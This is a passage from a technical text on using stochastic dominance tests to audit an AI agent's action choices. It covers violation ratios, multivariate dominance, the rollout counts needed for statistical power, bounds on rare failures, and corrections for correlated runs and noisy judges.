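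The area ratio does depend on the size of the loss, and at a limit of 0.1 the variant would fail once the worst loss passed about 83 dollars. But this is useful only if the distances between outcomes on the scale are meaningful. Converting dollars to euros doesn't affect the ratio, because it stretches every distance equally, but changing the distance between two grades does. Many agent evaluations use grades such as "harmful", "failed", "partly solved" and "solved", and the choice to score them −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of −20, 0, 1 and 2 is often habit. With the variant's probabilities, these two scales give the ratios in the first and last rows of the table. A developer could therefore make the same agent pass or fail by changing the spacing between grades, which is impossible with first-order dominance or γ.

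The area ratio is the better measure when outcomes are in dollars or another unit whose value to the principal is proportional to the amount. If outcomes can only be ranked, γ or the largest excess is easier to defend, provided the auditor also lists what happened in the worst rollouts.

### From neural networks to language models

Machine-learning researchers adopted almost dominance because a neural network's score changes from one training run to the next. *deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022) describes an example that Rotem Dror and colleagues used in 2019 to argue for the method. The example compares two training procedures, Adam and RMSprop, across thousands of versions of a program that labels words by part of speech. Adam had the higher mean accuracy (92.24% against 91.90%) and the higher minimum, while RMSprop had the higher median and maximum, so neither dominated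 the other.

Unlike Leshno and Levy's area ratio, the ratio in this literature squares the gap between the two quantiles at each level. It then divides the sum of the squares where C is worse by the sum of all the squares. In the original refund example, every gap is 50 dollars, so the result is again 0.0625. If the worst outcome is −500, however, the squared ratio is 0.87, although the variant's mean is still 5 dollars higher. The area ratio is only 0.40. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large losses, which an auditor may want, but the formula for k no longer applies, and a value above 0.5 no longer implies a lower mean.

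Ulmer and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate an upper confidence limit for this ratio, and call one model better if the limit is below a chosen threshold. They recommend a threshold of 0.2 because it gave an acceptable balance between false alarms and missed differences in simulations. Those simulations don't establish how large a violation a user can accept. The test gave fewer false alarms than standard tests when the simulated distributions were identical, but it missed real differences more often.

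Their demonstration also suggests caution with small samples. They trained a program to balance a pole on a cart. A direct comparison of two settings gave an upper limit of 0.02 in favour of one, but the table comparing three settings, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gives a value of 1.0 for the same pair in both directions.

*NeuralSolver* (2024) applies the method to models that learn to solve puzzles of different sizes, including a task that requires a sequence of decisions. The paper describes one model as stochastically dominant when the upper limit is 0. This claim is too strong, because a rare failure missing from the data would also be missing from every bootstrap sample.

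### Ranking language models by relative dominance

With many models, a single limit may leave some pairs unranked and rank others inconsistently. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* instead scores each model by the average of its squared violation ratios against all the others and ranks the model with the lowest average first. The paper calls the resulting order relative dominance. This removes the need to choose a limit, but the paper notes that with only two models, the method is the same as setting the limit at 0.5. A model's average also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

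The second-order scores replace each quantile with the running total of the quantiles up to that level. This total tracks how bad the worst outcomes are on average.

| Action | Average first-order ratio | Average second-order ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Risky variant | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Chosen action | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Alternative | 0.97 | 1.00 |

First-order relative dominance ranks the risky variant first, even though it is the action most likely to lose the customer money. Second-order relative dominance ranks the chosen action first. Ranking first does not mean that an action strictly dominates any other. The chosen action does dominate the alternative, but a reader could not tell this from the table alone.

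The paper ranked 12 language models on how well they followed instructions, using 5,000 test items and eight automatic metrics, most of which compare a model's answer with an expected one. It compared its rankings with the one that the same dominance tests gave when ChatGPT scored the answers, and with the mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. Second-order rankings based on the combined metrics agreed fairly well with the ChatGPT ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.7 and 0.75, where 1 means the same order. The mean win rate agreed less well with the ChatGPT ranking and changed more with sample size.

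Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the other rankings. Win rates don't measure how badly a model loses, so a model that is usually adequate and occasionally terrible can rank high. This supports comparing whole distributions. Agreement with ChatGPT is weaker evidence, because the study by Landesberg and Narayan showed that language-model judges have biases of their own.

A second experiment measured toxic language in five open models, all from 2023. Each model completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless prompts ten times, for a total of about 200,000 completions per model. An automatic classifier scored each completion on six measures, such as insults and threats. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most toxic, and toxicity increased with size across the three Llama 2 models. First-order and second-order rankings agreed when the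 toxic and harmless prompts were combined.

The details of the set-up affected the rankings more than the order of dominance did. On harmless prompts alone, the smallest Llama 2 model ranked first. When the classifier read the prompt together with the completion, Falcon 40B rose from fourth place to second. An auditor who scores an agent's messages would also have to choose how much of the conversation to include.

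### Combining several metrics

An agent's outcome usually has several parts, such as the money recovered, the time taken and whether the agent exposed private data. Dominance requires a single ordered outcome, so researchers often combine the metrics into one number. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* converts each score to its percentile among all models' scores, then takes a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. This method is quick to compute and puts metrics with different units on the same scale.

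Converting results to percentiles also discards the distances between them, so a leak of one address and a leak of a million may rank next to each other. Combining the percentiles lets good results on one metric make up for bad results on another. With equal weights, a rollout at the 90th percentile for money and the 10th for privacy scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, the same as a rollout at the 30th percentile for both. Someone also has to choose the weights, which means assuming some of the principal's preferences before the test begins.

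The paper also tests scoring each output by the share of all outputs it beats on every metric. This accounts for how the metrics vary together, but it needs far more data. If eight metrics were independent, an output at the median on all of them would beat only 1 in 256 others on every metric. The ranking needed a larger sample to stabilize, and computing the scores for 5,000 items took an hour and a half instead of less than a second.

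Testing each metric separately and then merging the rankings avoids the combined score but ignores which outcomes occur together. Suppose that actions C and A each recover the money in half of all rollouts and each expose private data in half. They are identical on each metric, but C exposes data only when it recovers the money, and A only when it fails to. Half the time, A gets the customer a refund without a leak, and the other half it fails to get the refund and leaks data. C never produces either of these outcomes.

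*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) defines dominance over all the metrics together. C dominates A if one can pair the outcomes of C with those of A, respecting the probabilities of each, so that C is at least as good on every metric in every pair. In the example of refunds and leaks, no such pairing exists in either direction, so neither action dominates.

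To measure a violation, they pair A's results with C's so that the total penalty is as small as possible, a problem known as optimal transport. The penalty for each pair depends on how far C falls short of A on each metric. They then divide this smallest total by the smallest total possible when differences in both directions count. With one metric and squared shortfalls, the result is the squared ratio described above.

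Estimating the exact ratio takes an impractical amount of data. The error can shrink as slowly as n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of outputs and d is the number of metrics. With nine metrics, halving the error could take 512 times as many outputs. To avoid this, Rioux and colleagues add a penalty that favours more diffuse pairings. The error of the modified ratio shrinks at the usual rate, n to the power −1/2, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. They also prove that the bootstrap gives valid confidence intervals for the modified ratio.

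The modified ratio is harder to interpret, partly because it uses a smooth cost function that never reaches zero. With the cost setting from the language-model experiment, a model that was always exactly one unit ahead on every metric would have a ratio of about 0.43 instead of 0, so an auditor can't reuse a limit such as 0.1 from the single-metric case. The ratio is better for ranking several options than for reaching a verdict about two.

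In that experiment, Rioux and colleagues ranked 12 language models on nine metrics, using between 100 and 5,000 test items. Their ranking was closer to the one based on ChatGPT's scores than were the rankings from either way of combining the metrics into one number, and it did not need especially large samples. They suggest that this is because the method keeps the relationships between metrics, but they did not test that explanation separately.

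*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) describes a method that doesn't require weights. The analyst states which outcomes are better than others and, where she can, which improvements are larger than others. One option dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function consistent with those statements. An auditor could say that a leak is worse than a failed refund without saying how much worse. If she makes fewer such statements, the method will leave more pairs of actions unranked.

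### Has anyone tested an agent's own choices?

All of these studies compare models or training methods. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a dominance test to compare the actions an agent chose with those it didn't choose, though an example may exist. The closest work compares something else or uses dominance for another purpose.

Huang compares whole agents on public leaderboards and concludes that calling one better requires a stated target and decision rule as well as a score. Similarly, a claim of almost dominance means little without the measure used for violations of dominance and the limit set on them. Arnold and colleagues provide tests of dominance for data that arrive over time, but not an audit of an agent's decisions.

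*Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) includes a rule that picks the action most likely to give the best outcome in a given case. This rule can pick a dominated action. Suppose three states are equally likely, and C yields 4, 1 and 2 in them while A yields 1, 2 and 3. C dominates A, because its outcomes in ascending order are 1, 2 and 4, against 1, 2 and 3 for A. But A gives the better outcome in two of the three states, so the rule picks A. Applying the rule also requires the joint distribution of the actions' outcomes, which separate rollouts don't provide.

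*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses first-order dominance in training. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer an expert's goals from their behaviour. In one version of the paper's framework, the returns from the expert's behaviour should dominate those from any behaviour the system learns. The method therefore assumes that the expert chose well, which an auditor would want to test.

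An auditor could compare actions using the same calculations that the benchmarking studies used to compare models. The main difficulty would be getting enough data. Those studies had up to 5,000 scored answers or 200,000 completions for each model, whereas Zhang's replays of household tasks, a large study of its kind, had 32 runs for each action.

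## How many rollouts the tests need

An auditor can estimate in advance how many rollouts she needs to establish dominance. The estimate requires rough values for both CDFs, a significance level and a target power, usually 80%. The calculation below assumes the rollouts are independent. Correlated rollouts carry less information, so she would need more.

### One threshold at a time

With n rollouts of each action, the sample gap at a threshold is on average equal to the true gap, and its variance is V/n, where

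V = F_A(1 − F_A) + F_C(1 − F_C).

The t value at that threshold is therefore roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of gap × √(n/V). It has to exceed 1.645. A normal variable falls more than 0.842 below its mean 20% of the time, so t exceeds 1.645 in 80% of audits if its mean is 1.645 + 0.842. Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / gap².

The table applies this to the claim that the chosen action dominates the alternative in the refund example. The last two columns show how often t would exceed 1.645 at each threshold.

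| Threshold | Gap | V | Rollouts of each action for 80% power | Power with 340 | Power with 460 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.05 | 0.1375 | 340 | 80.0% | 89.4% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 278 | 86.5% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 229 | 91.7% | 97.0% |

The lowest threshold needs the most rollouts, even though V is smallest there, because the gap is half as large and the formula divides by its square.

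### All thresholds together

With 340 rollouts of each action, the auditor has an 80% chance of passing the test at the lowest threshold, but she needs all three t values to exceed 1.645 in the same audit. Her overall power is therefore at most 80%, which it reaches only if the other two tests never fail when the first one passes. In the worst case, no two tests fail in the same audit, so the failure probabilities add up to 20.0 + 13.5 + 8.3 = 41.8% and her power is 58%.

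The true power depends on how strongly the three t values are correlated. Their correlations are positive, between about 0.15 and 0.42, because a rollout that loses 50 dollars counts at every threshold. A normal approximation with these correlations puts the power at about 68%.

With 460 rollouts of each action, the three failure probabilities add up to 19.6%, so the power is at least 80% whatever the correlations are. An auditor willing to rely on the correlations could use about 430. The bootstrap version of the test has a lower critical value and would need roughly 400.

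Comparing the two means would take only about 155 rollouts of each action for the same power. Establishing dominance takes about three times as many in this example, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the principal's attitude to risk.

All these numbers are calculated from known CDFs, but an auditor who knew the CDFs wouldn't need the audit. A small pilot doesn't help much, because with 50 rollouts of each action, the standard error of the gap at the lowest threshold is about 0.05, as large as the gap itself. If the chosen action's true loss rate were 7% instead of 5%, the lowest threshold alone would require about 1,070 rollouts of each action instead of 340. It is safer to ask the principal for the smallest difference in loss rates that would matter and to plan for that difference.

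### How the minimum-t test behaves in simulations

The formula relies on large-sample approximations, so it helps to check the test on known distributions. Davidson and Duclos drew the alternative's outcomes uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave the other distribution, C, a lower CDF everywhere except at 0.5, where the two curves touched. C therefore just failed to dominate by their definition, which is the hardest case for the test. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 at the 5% level, with 10,000 repetitions for the version that uses the normal table.

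| Observations of A | Observations of C | False rejections, normal table | False rejections, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 43 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 91 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 187 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 1,024 | 763 | 4.2% | 5.1% |

Neither version falsely found dominance too often. But with 64 observations of A, the normal-table version's false-positive rate was only a fifth of the permitted rate, and a test that strict misses real dominance more often than it has to. The bootstrap version's rate was accurate from about 128 observations, while the normal-table version's was still 4.4% with 4,096. When the two distributions were identical, neither version ever rejected the null hypothesis.

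Davidson and Duclos then lowered C's curve around the middle of the range, by 0.10 at the point where the curves had touched, so that C did dominate. With 64 observations of A and 43 of C, the bootstrap test established dominance slightly more than 14% of the time at the 5% level and almost 28% at the 10% level. The normal-table version established it only modestly more than 5% of the time at the 5% level. By the formula above, a test at the middle threshold alone would have succeeded about 27% of the time. Most of the difference comes from also having to pass near both ends of the range.

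In a second design, C's advantage grew from 0.02 at the bottom of the tested range to 0.175 near the top. Power was much lower than in the first design. With 128 observations of A, the normal-table version established dominance less than 5% of the time. The bootstrap version needed between 256 and 512 observations to do as well as it had with 64 in the first design. Power fell because the gap at the bottom was only 0.02, and by the formula that threshold alone requires about 2,500 rollouts of each action.

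These designs used continuous outcomes. Davidson and Duclos also ran a few simulations with outcomes grouped into grades, as many agent scores are, and got similar results.

### Detecting a violation

Tests of the opposite null also need enough rollouts to have a reasonable chance of detecting a violation. The earlier figures for the risky variant give the number of rollouts at which an observed violation of 0.02 becomes significant. But if the true violation is 0.02, the observed one will be smaller in about half of all audits, so that many rollouts gives a power of only about 50%.

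In *Tests for First-Order Stochastic Dominance*, Ledwina and Wyłupek compared the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with several alternatives to measure how much power it loses in the tails. One alternative divides the gap at each threshold by √(H(1 − H)), where H is the share of pooled outcomes at or below that threshold. This divisor is small in the tails, so gaps there count for more.

Ledwina and Wyłupek used 5,000 observations from each distribution and a 1% significance level. In five designs with violations nearer the centre, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had a power of 67% to 87%. In four designs with a violation in one tail, its power was 50%, 20%, 13% and 0.1%. The last figure is below the 1% rate at which the test is allowed to reject a true null hypothesis. The weighted test's power stayed between 65% and 70% in all nine designs, partly because Ledwina and Wyłupek had set the size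 of each violation so that a closely related test would have about that much power. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's loss of power in the tails is therefore the more informative result.

The table applies this to the false claim that the risky variant dominates the alternative, tested at the 5% level. The weighted version uses a simple correction for having three thresholds.

| Basis of the critical value | Rollouts of each action for 50% power | Rollouts of each action for 80% power |
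|---|---|---|
| Equal continuous distributions | 7,500 | 11,100 |
| Equal distributions with four outcomes | 3,900 | 6,600 |
| Weighted gaps | 2,200 | 4,300 |
| Lowest threshold only | 1,300 | 3,000 |

Even the best method needs about 3,000 rollouts of each action to detect that the variant loses customers' money 12% of the time instead of 10%.

Linton and colleagues compared the contact-set test with the standard bootstrap and with subsampling, using lognormal designs that Barrett and Donald had also used. Their null is broader than the one above because it holds if either distribution dominates the other, so rejecting it means that the curves cross. In one design, the first distribution's typical value is almost twice the second's, but the first is more likely to produce very low values, much like the risky variant. The violation is 0.061, three times the variant's. The table shows how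 often each first-order test detected the crossing at the 5% level over 1,000 repetitions. The ranges cover three choices of cutoff for the contact-set test.

| Test | 50 observations each | 500 observations each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, standard bootstrap | 17% | 99% |
| Largest gap, subsampling | 26% | 97% |
| Largest gap, contact set | 38–56% | 100% |
| Summed squares, standard bootstrap | 2% | 64% |
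| Summed squares, contact set | 16–40% | 100% |

The choice of method mattered even more for second-order dominance. In this design, with 1,000 observations of each, the summed-squares test never detected the crossing with the standard bootstrap but always did with the contact-set bootstrap.

The extra power comes with too many false rejections when the cutoff is too small. In one second-order design with two identical distributions and 1,000 observations of each, the false rejection rate was 18% to 22% with the smallest cutoff and near 6% with the largest, compared with a target of 5%.

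Linton and colleagues also include a design that they classify as first-order dominance, although the two CDFs cross. Both distributions are lognormal, and the one that is usually better is also more spread out. At an outcome of 0.70, its CDF is about 2.2% and the other's is 1.7%. This violation of half a percentage point is easy to overlook, even for specialists who specified the distributions. With 1,000 observations of each, the standard largest-gap test rejected dominance only 2% of the time.

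Tse and Zhang (2004), in *A Monte Carlo Investigation of Some Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, compared three older tests on independent samples. An earlier test by Davidson and Duclos appeared to be the best, while the test by Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh was overly conservative and less powerful than the other two. *The sizes and powers of some stochastic dominance tests* also found that the earlier Davidson-Duclos test performed better when the data were correlated or had unequal variances. But an auditor who wants to establish dominance shouldn't switch to a more powerful test that supports a weaker conclusion.

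### Rare disasters

None of these sample sizes is large enough to reliably detect harms that happen once in a thousand rollouts. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a customer's database, an audit of 460 rollouts, which is enough for the refund comparison, has a 63% chance (0.999⁴⁶⁰) of finding no deletions.

A clean record still limits how high the rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

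(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 460 rollouts without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.65%. If each failure cost $10,000, failures at that rate would cost an average of $65 per rollout, more than five times the $12.50 by which the chosen action's mean exceeds the alternative's.

The auditor needs about 3,000 rollouts without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000. She is likely to get them only if the true rate is well below that limit. An action that fails once in 10,000 rollouts passes about 74% of the time, while one that fails once in 1,000 passes only about 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 rollouts raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 1,000.

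Comparing two failure rates takes more data than bounding one. The table shows how many rollouts of each action the auditor would need for an 80% chance of establishing, at the 5% level, that C fails half as often as A.

| A's failure rate | C's failure rate | Rollouts of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 340 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 37,000 |

If the failure rates are ten times lower, the test needs about ten times as many rollouts. If neither action fails in n rollouts, the auditor can't say which is safer, but she can say with 95% confidence that C's failure rate exceeds A's by at most 3/n, because the difference can't be larger than C's own rate.

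The auditor needs fewer rollouts if they know where failures can occur. Suppose that disasters can happen only in refund cases where the agent has access to the company's bank account, and that these make up 2% of all cases. After 60 clean rollouts on such cases, the upper limit on the disaster rate is 5% for them and 0.1% for all cases together. Reaching the same overall limit by sampling from all cases would take 3,000 clean rollouts. The 0.1% limit doesn't hold if disasters can also happen in the other 98% of cases, so the auditor should base the claim that they can't on the agent's permissions and not just on its past behaviour.

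### How many runs agent evaluations use

Recent evaluations of agents use far fewer runs per decision than these tests require. The office-work benchmark CoworkerBench scored three runs of each task, and Canale and Soulis replayed each failed run five times. With Zhang's 32 rollouts of each action, only about one audit in five would clear the lowest threshold in the refund example, before considering the other two thresholds.

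The main reason is cost. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate agents that search computer systems for security weaknesses. Repeated runs on realistic targets are expensive, and Conde and colleagues expect many studies to have too few runs to support strong claims from significance tests alone. If a rollout took 20 minutes and cost 2 dollars, the 920 rollouts in the refund comparison would cost 1,840 dollars and take about 307 hours if they ran one at a time. That may be reasonable for one important decision, but not for every decision in a long task.

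For small studies, Conde and colleagues recommend reporting an effect size as well as a significance test. They suggest Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the typical standard deviation. This is a sensible addition when comparing means, but it can mislead in a dominance audit. Compared with the alternative, the chosen action has a d of 0.28 and the risky variant has a d of 0.30, so the variant looks slightly better even though only the chosen action dominates the alternative. An auditor with few rollouts would do better to report the gap at each threshold with a confidence interval.

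Conde and colleagues also score several runs together, counting the distinct weaknesses found across them, because security teams often test the same system repeatedly. If the principal will use an agent in campaigns of five runs, the relevant outcome is the result of a whole campaign, so an auditor who needs 460 outcomes would have to run each action 2,300 times.

An auditor can get a larger sample by pooling runs from many tasks, as long as her question is about the whole mix of tasks. CoworkerBench has 94 tasks with three runs each, which gives 282 runs of an agent. But runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so the 282 runs may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent runs.

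### Spending runs on the noisiest tasks

An auditor with a fixed list of tasks can estimate the average pass rate more precisely from the same number of rollouts by running the more variable tasks more often. A task that the agent passes half the time has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that it passes 98% of the time has a variance of about 0.02. The best split of 100 rollouts between these two tasks, called Neyman allocation, is proportional to their standard deviations and gives 78 to the first and 22 to the second. The variance of the estimated average is then 24% lower than with 50 rollouts each.

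The difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know the pass rates in advance. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, solve this in two stages:

1. They run every task the same small number of times.
2. They estimate each task's variance with a model that also uses the results of the other tasks, so a task that passed every pilot run doesn't get a variance of zero.
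3. They divide the remaining rollouts according to these estimates, with at least one new rollout for every task.
4. They combine the averages from the two stages, using weights that they fixed before the evaluation.

Fixing the weights in advance keeps the combined average correct, even though the pilot results determine where the later rollouts go.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on six language models and 18 groups of benchmark questions, using 1,024 responses from each model to each question. Compared with giving every task the same number of rollouts, the method reduced the variance of the benchmark average by 12.8% with a budget of 8 rollouts per task and by 33.6% with 64. Equal allocation would need about 50% more rollouts to match the larger reduction. Perfect knowledge of the pass rates would have reduced the variance by about 60%. The method did worse than equal allocation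 in one case, where it raised the variance by at most 2.4%.

These were question-answering and coding benchmarks, where 32 rollouts per problem can be routine. On one set of competition mathematics problems, 32 rollouts still left a margin of error of 1.85 percentage points for one model, and halving it would take four times as many. Agent evaluations with three runs per task have few runs to spare for a pilot.

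An auditor could use the method for one threshold of a dominance test by scoring each rollout only on whether its outcome is above that threshold. However, the noisiest tasks may differ between thresholds. A type of refund claim that pays either nothing or 50 dollars is noisy at a threshold of 0, but it never loses money, so running it doesn't help her measure losses. She should therefore allocate rollouts for the threshold with the largest required sample, which in the refund example is −50. A pilot is least reliable at that threshold, since 8 pilot rollouts of a task with a 5% loss rate will show no loss 66% of the time. She also has to calculate the standard error from the separate tasks, because the formula for V assumes that each rollout is a random draw from the whole mix.

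Dividing rollouts unevenly between the two actions saves much less. At the lowest threshold in the refund example, the best split would give the alternative 58% of the rollouts and reduce the total from 680 to about 664.

Waiting for the slowest pilot run leaves machines idle, so Shen and colleagues' software starts some second-stage runs early and discards those that the final allocation doesn't need. It keeps runs according to numbers assigned before they start, not the order in which they finish. An auditor who stopped after the first 460 completed rollouts would include too many short ones. If an agent's worst failures come at the end of long, confused runs, her sample would make the action look safer than it is.

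## When rollouts are not independent

The figure of 460 rollouts per action assumes that the rollouts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Agent rollouts often are not independent. If a refund claim is hard, all ten attempts at it are likely to fail, so ten failures on one claim are weaker evidence than ten failures on ten different claims.

If the auditor replays one decision to draw a conclusion about that situation only, separate replays from the same restored state are independent and need no correction. If she wants a conclusion about refund claims in general, the claims themselves are a sample, and all the runs of one claim form a cluster.

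### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the rollouts in a cluster are. To apply it to a dominance test, the auditor scores each rollout 1 if its outcome is at or below a threshold z and 0 otherwise. Then ρ is the share of this score's variance that comes from differences between tasks. It ranges from 0, where knowing the task doesn't help predict the score, to 1, where all rollouts of a task end on the same side of z.

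With m runs of each task, the variance of the sample CDF at z is larger than it would be with independent rollouts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. The 1 comes from the variance of each rollout, and (m − 1)ρ from its correlation with the m − 1 other runs of the same task. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide for trials that assign whole classes to a teaching method, multiplies the ordinary sample size by this factor. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 460 independent rollouts become about 1,700 of each action, on roughly 170 tasks.

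| Runs per task | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Rollouts of each action | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 460 | 460 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 740 | 245 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,700 | 170 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 7,200 | 144 |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 138 |

More runs per task can't replace more tasks. However large m is, k tasks provide at most as much information as k/ρ independent rollouts, so with ρ = 0.3 the auditor needs at least 138 tasks. At that correlation, the 94 tasks in CoworkerBench are equivalent to about 176 independent rollouts with three runs each, and to no more than about 313 with any number of runs.

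The correlation can differ a lot between thresholds. Suppose the bank charges a fee in a tenth of refund claims, and the chosen action loses 50 dollars in half of its rollouts on those claims and never on the others. Its overall loss rate is still 5%, but ρ at the −50 threshold is 0.47. If the action ends at or below zero in 60% of rollouts on claims with a fee and about 27% on the rest, ρ at the zero threshold is only 0.05. With ten rollouts per claim, the design effect is 5.3 at −50 and 1.4 at zero. The auditor therefore has to estimate ρ at each threshold, because an average would understate the correlation at the lowest thresholds, where she already needs the most rollouts.

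Ignoring the correlation makes tests reject true nulls too often. With a design effect of 3.7, a t-test at one threshold that should reject a true null 5% of the time rejects it about 20% of the time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's false rejection rate is even higher, at 0.05 to the power 1/3.7, or about 44%, if the two distributions are equal and the design effect applies to the whole curve. These errors lead an auditor to wrongly accuse an agent if the null is dominance, or wrongly clear it if the null is non-dominance.

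In the refund example, suppose the auditor's 460 rollouts of each action come from ten runs on each of 46 claims, with different claims for the two actions. If she treats the rollouts as independent, the smallest t is 2.89 and the p-value is 0.002, so she reports dominance. If ρ is 0.3 at every threshold, the correct t is 1.50 and the p-value is about 0.07.

### How similar repeated runs are in practice

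Measured correlations for agents are mostly higher than 0.3. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. With a correlation of 0.77 and ten runs per task, the refund audit would need about 3,700 rollouts of each action. Correlations in education research are lower, mostly between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

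Mustahsan and colleagues treat a low correlation as a sign of an unreliable agent or benchmark, but it also means that repeated runs of the same task give an auditor more information. Their formula estimates the variance between tasks from the variance of the task averages, which includes some run-to-run noise, so it overstates the correlation when there are few runs. With 64 runs the error is negligible, but with three runs a true correlation of 0.30 would come out at about 0.43. The auditor can correct this by dividing the within-task variance by the number of runs and subtracting the result from the variance of the task averages.

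*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten runs of every task in each of 12 set-ups. The best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the whole benchmark. Every run used the same tasks, so this spread reflects only within-task randomness. It implies a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11, about half of the total variance of 0.23, so ρ is about 0.5. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.74 for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

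The spread between runs therefore understates the uncertainty about coding tasks in general. Averaging DeepSWE-preview's ten runs reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points for those 500 tasks, but only to about 1.6 points for the wider population of tasks they represent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on fixed questions don't capture the noise from the choice of questions.

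In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied an agent's instructions, time limit, model and other settings on four scientific tasks, with five runs of every combination. In 42% of the combinations, some runs finished and others did not. The share was 18% for a set of astronomy questions and 72% for predicting how RNA molecules fold. They conclude that a reliable comparison of configurations takes about five runs of each. That is reasonable advice for those four tasks, but a claim about scientific work in general would rest on only four clusters, one per task.

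Estimates of run-to-run variation are noisy. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of customer-service agents, reports standard deviations over three trials that range from 0.5 to 9.2 points across models and types of service. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three trials runs from about half the estimate to six times it, so chance could explain much of the difference between the reported values.

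Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word every time, doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points, because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Zero temperature also changed the agent's performance, and in one set-up DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds that a lower temperature can turn randomness within questions into differences between them, which triples the variance between questions in his example. An auditor should test the agent at the temperature it will actually run at.

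### Shared environments, users, judges and markets

Rollouts of different tasks can also depend on one another. If ten rollouts use the same database and one deletes a table, the others may fail too. A slow server or a request limit can affect a whole batch. When an agent keeps a memory between cases, an early mistake can recur for weeks. The auditor can prevent much of this by giving each rollout a fresh copy of the environment and an empty memory. If the deployed agent keeps a memory, erasing it would change the agent, so she should run several separate histories and treat each one as a cluster.

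Many benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and its average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, found only a small spread when it changed the simulated user for one agent. Using the same simulated user for both actions removes from the comparison any effect that user has on both equally, but not an advantage that one action has only with that user. For example, a curt reply could score well because a patient simulated customer tolerates it, even though a real customer would not.

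A shared automated judge causes a similar problem. *CyclicJudge* (2026) split the variation in scores into parts due to the scenario, the generated answer and the judge. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the judges' consistent tendencies to score high or low accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score under the default settings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding items reduces the noise from items but not from the judge. If the judge scores one action higher for its style, that error recurs in every rollout.

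Judges also vary from one reading to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' own randomness. Such noise can reduce power and can also make one option falsely appear to dominate another. Suppose a judge confuses a loss of 50 dollars with breaking even one time in five, in either direction. The risky variant's apparent loss rate rises from 12% to 12.2%, while the alternative's rises from 10% to 14%. The variant would then seem to dominate the alternative, and more rollouts would make the auditor more confident of this.

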